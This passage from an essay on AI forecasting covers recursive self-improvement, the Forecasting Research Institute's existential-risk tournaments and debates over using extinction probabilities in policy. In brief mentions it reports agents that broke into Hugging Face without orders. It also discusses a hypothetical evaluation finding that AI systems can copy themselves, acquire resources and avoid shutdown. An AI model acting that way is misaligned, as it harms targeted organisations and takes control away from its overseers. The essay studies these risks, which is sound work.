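With the tenfold estimate, even 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

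Other bottlenecks could stop the loop. New algorithms need testing, which takes computing power, and some may work only in larger models. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks apples, and notes that several observers think such agents have so far found only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If the remaining improvements are much harder, early success will overstate how much more the agents can achieve.

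The loop could also speed up AI research without speeding up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI may advance fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and much of programming. Hacking has some of the same advantages, because it is easy to tell whether an attack got into a system. Economic growth could therefore stay at 2% while hacking, one of the more dangerous capabilities, improved very quickly.

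### Which trend to extend

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about the history of technological change, not about AI itself. The growth debate partly supports this, since the two sides often accept the same figures but extend different trends. However, some of these trends can't continue together. If AI companies spent 1% of world output and tripled their spending every year, they would need more than the entire world's output within five years, unless output grew much faster. Either economic growth has to speed up or growth in AI spending has to slow, and slower spending growth may slow progress in capabilities. Someone who extends the recent rise in capabilities for a decade therefore assumes either that economic growth will break from its trend or that AI can keep improving without a matching rise in spending.

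Growth figures alone will take a long time to reveal a change in the growth rate, unless the change is huge. If growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 16 years of data to distinguish clearly from chance. Growth of 30% would be obvious within a year, but by then it would be late to start preparing.

Other data could distinguish the views sooner. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the share of working hours in which people use AI should rise slowly even as models improve, and firms that adopt better models should still need years to benefit. If AI speeds up its own adoption, that delay should shrink with each generation of models. Researchers could measure the delay by following firms from the day they adopt a model.

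The most useful test of the research loop would be a trial in which an AI company randomly gives some teams a new model and others the previous one, then compares how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to this list the length of each development cycle and how much of one model's improvement carries over to the next. Its model implies that feedback can pass the critical level before any acceleration is visible, so these measurements could provide a warning that growth figures and capability scores would not.

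## Forecasters who start from base rates, and how they have scored

People who expect AI to follow past trends and people who expect it to break them can argue for years without either side having to admit a mistake. Forecasting tournaments make both sides state probabilities that others can check later, which makes them the nearest thing to a direct test of the outside view. They don't suit this subject well, however. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on existential risks comes slowly and that good short-range stand-ins for long-range outcomes are hard to find. (Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose research on political forecasting first identified superforecasters.)

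### The 2022 tournament

Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

Clancy (2024) describes the stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams argued and revised again. Finally, everyone saw what the other teams had concluded and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this.

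The organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so they promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded persuasive explanations and correct predictions of other participants' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and the institute's researchers later reported the figures for AI separately. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

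| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war, but the ratios were much more alike. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%, according to a commenter on the announcement). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how easily anything could wipe out humanity, rather than about AI in particular.

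The experts were also an unusual sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating extinction risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

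### Why so few people changed their minds

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander writes that the project was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good answers, but they didn't converge.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have failed to persuade each other because they mostly looked for support for what they already believed, especially if their forecasts could not be proved wrong for decades. Ideal reasoners who exchanged their best evidence for four months should have changed each other's views. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were.

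This is suggestive, but someone could believe without contradiction that AI will be harmless until 2030 and very dangerous later. The explanation also applies to superforecasters, whose views the experts didn't change much.

Participants also blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for comments that he forgot his reasoning. Others thought written threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions, or that strong team identity had made people stubborn.

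### Pairing sceptics with people worried about AI

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Members of the two groups met on video calls and had to summarise each other's views.

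The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

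They differed more in how they used past cases. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and some recalled false alarms such as the millennium bug. The worried group had its own precedent, the mammal extinctions that Steinhardt also considered. Some of its members also thought AI would change the world too much for any base rate to help, while the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

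Even so, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament allowed for unprecedented events. They gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. That was slightly higher than their 3.62% for a non-engineered pathogen, although only natural diseases have ever killed on that scale.

One of the worried participants noticed that the two sides also broke the problem into steps differently. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8³, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance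 of extinction. Any outcome looks unlikely once a forecaster has listed enough requirements for it, so making a fair estimate means examining the requirements for survival as carefully as those for extinction.

Despite their different headline forecasts, both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, that AI would do drastic harm within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making most lives miserable. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

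Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find events that could happen by 2030 and would bring the sceptics and the worried participants closer together. The best candidate was a finding by METR, or a similar organisation, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%.

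For one fairly typical pair, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, such a finding would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and its absence would narrow it to 19.2. The pair's combined probability of the finding was about 22%, so the expected gap was

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

Even the best question would therefore close only about 5% of the gap.

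Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave one kind of demonstration, because they attacked a real company without orders. The METR question requires more, because evaluators would have to conclude that AI can also copy itself and resist being switched off. If they did, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's estimate.

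### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about how language models would perform on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

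| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters had predicted the gold medal for 2035 and the experts for 2030. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by between two and four to one.

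Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than both groups had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

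Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Among these forecasters, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

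The success of the two rules shows that detailed knowledge doesn't always beat extrapolating a trend. They did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters would expect the rules to do well on such questions, and we can learn little from their success about how to predict a structural break.

### The institute's 2026 surveys

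In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) says the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

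Superforecasters therefore no longer expected slower progress than experts did, at least on this question. In 2022, they had given a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts had given 9%. The questions differ too much to show how much either group's views have changed, but the Bostrom question will publicly test the tournament's forecasts again in four years.

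In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute argues that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts in its earlier survey on biological risk also underestimated progress on the virology test.

This is a good reason to raise forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to bring the date of 2050 forward by the same proportion, because AGI on this definition arrives only when there is no occupation left in which people do better. The sceptics in the 2023 study expected a long tail of difficult tasks and compared it with the slow progress of self-driving cars. Still, a forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI should give some weight to the possibility that the tail is shorter than it looks.

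### From short-range skill to long-range risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best short-range forecasters did not agree about the risk of extinction, so their record doesn't favor any particular estimate. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

That is weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over, because the test used only 38 questions and the groups differed little in accuracy. Most research on skilled forecasting covers political events less than two years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one longer study, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation of base rates on at least some types of questions, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

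Ordinary scoring can hardly measure skill at judging very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and 0.000001 for a forecast of 0.1%, so a tenfold disagreement about the risk changes the score by about 0.0001. For an ordinary event that doesn't happen, forecasting 60% instead of 50% raises the penalty by 0.11, about a thousand times as much.

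Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group's forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to one. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts by about eight to one, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts.

### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

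In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. This argument is separate from their case that AI will spread slowly. A forecaster can estimate a probability from a record of similar cases, derive it from a well-tested theory, or rely on personal judgement. Car insurers can count millions of past accidents, but human extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class, and no established theory exists from which to calculate its probability. That leaves judgement, and nobody can check whether people judge such events well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on someone's intuition doesn't provide any.

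A public survey that accompanied the tournament gives some support to their argument. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most of the experts had already thought about the risks. But even a small fraction of that effect would matter when the disagreement is between 0.38% and 3%.

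The usual reply is that decisions require some estimate, even if nobody writes it down. A government that ignores a danger has in effect judged it too small to justify precautions. And if a 3% estimate of the chance of extinction is too poorly founded to justify restrictions, a 0.38% estimate is too poorly founded to justify leaving things as they are.

Clancy shows how much can depend on the choice. He asked whether faster science would still be good for people if it also brought engineered pandemics sooner. From the tournament, he inferred that the experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction from such pandemics was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, using the experts' figure, faster science would do more harm than good if humanity's future was worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Using the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to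 be worth vastly more. Clancy considers these forecasts the best available and leans towards the superforecasters. His example supports the reply, because his question can't be answered without an estimate. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the answer depends on a 140-fold disagreement that scoring is unlikely to settle.

The case for some policies doesn't depend on the exact probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worth taking even if that risk were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. One participant in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against very costly measures, such as a long halt to AI research.

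### Faster progress and greater harm

The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress might seem to show that they also underestimate the danger. Whether they do depends on which part of the forecast was wrong. In simplified form,

chance of disaster = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance of disaster if it does.

Better test scores are mainly evidence about the first factor. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. If no other capability were needed, becoming certain of powerful AI would raise an estimate of 0.12% to only about 0.13%.

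The date of 2450 could matter much more. Sceptics thought AI would need centuries to displace humans, and they spread their 30% chance of drastic harm over a thousand years. If rapid progress persuaded them that it would take only decades, much of that risk would move into this century. Some of that risk is of harms less severe than extinction, but their estimate of extinction by 2100 should also rise.

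Economic effects are an even less certain guide to danger. Participants in the 2023 study estimated how their forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Such growth might mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people had learned to control it. Progress in programming and mathematics also did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides.

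Forecasters can also underestimate what AI can do on a test, as they did with the virology test, while overestimating what it lets people do, as they did with the laboratory trial with beginners.
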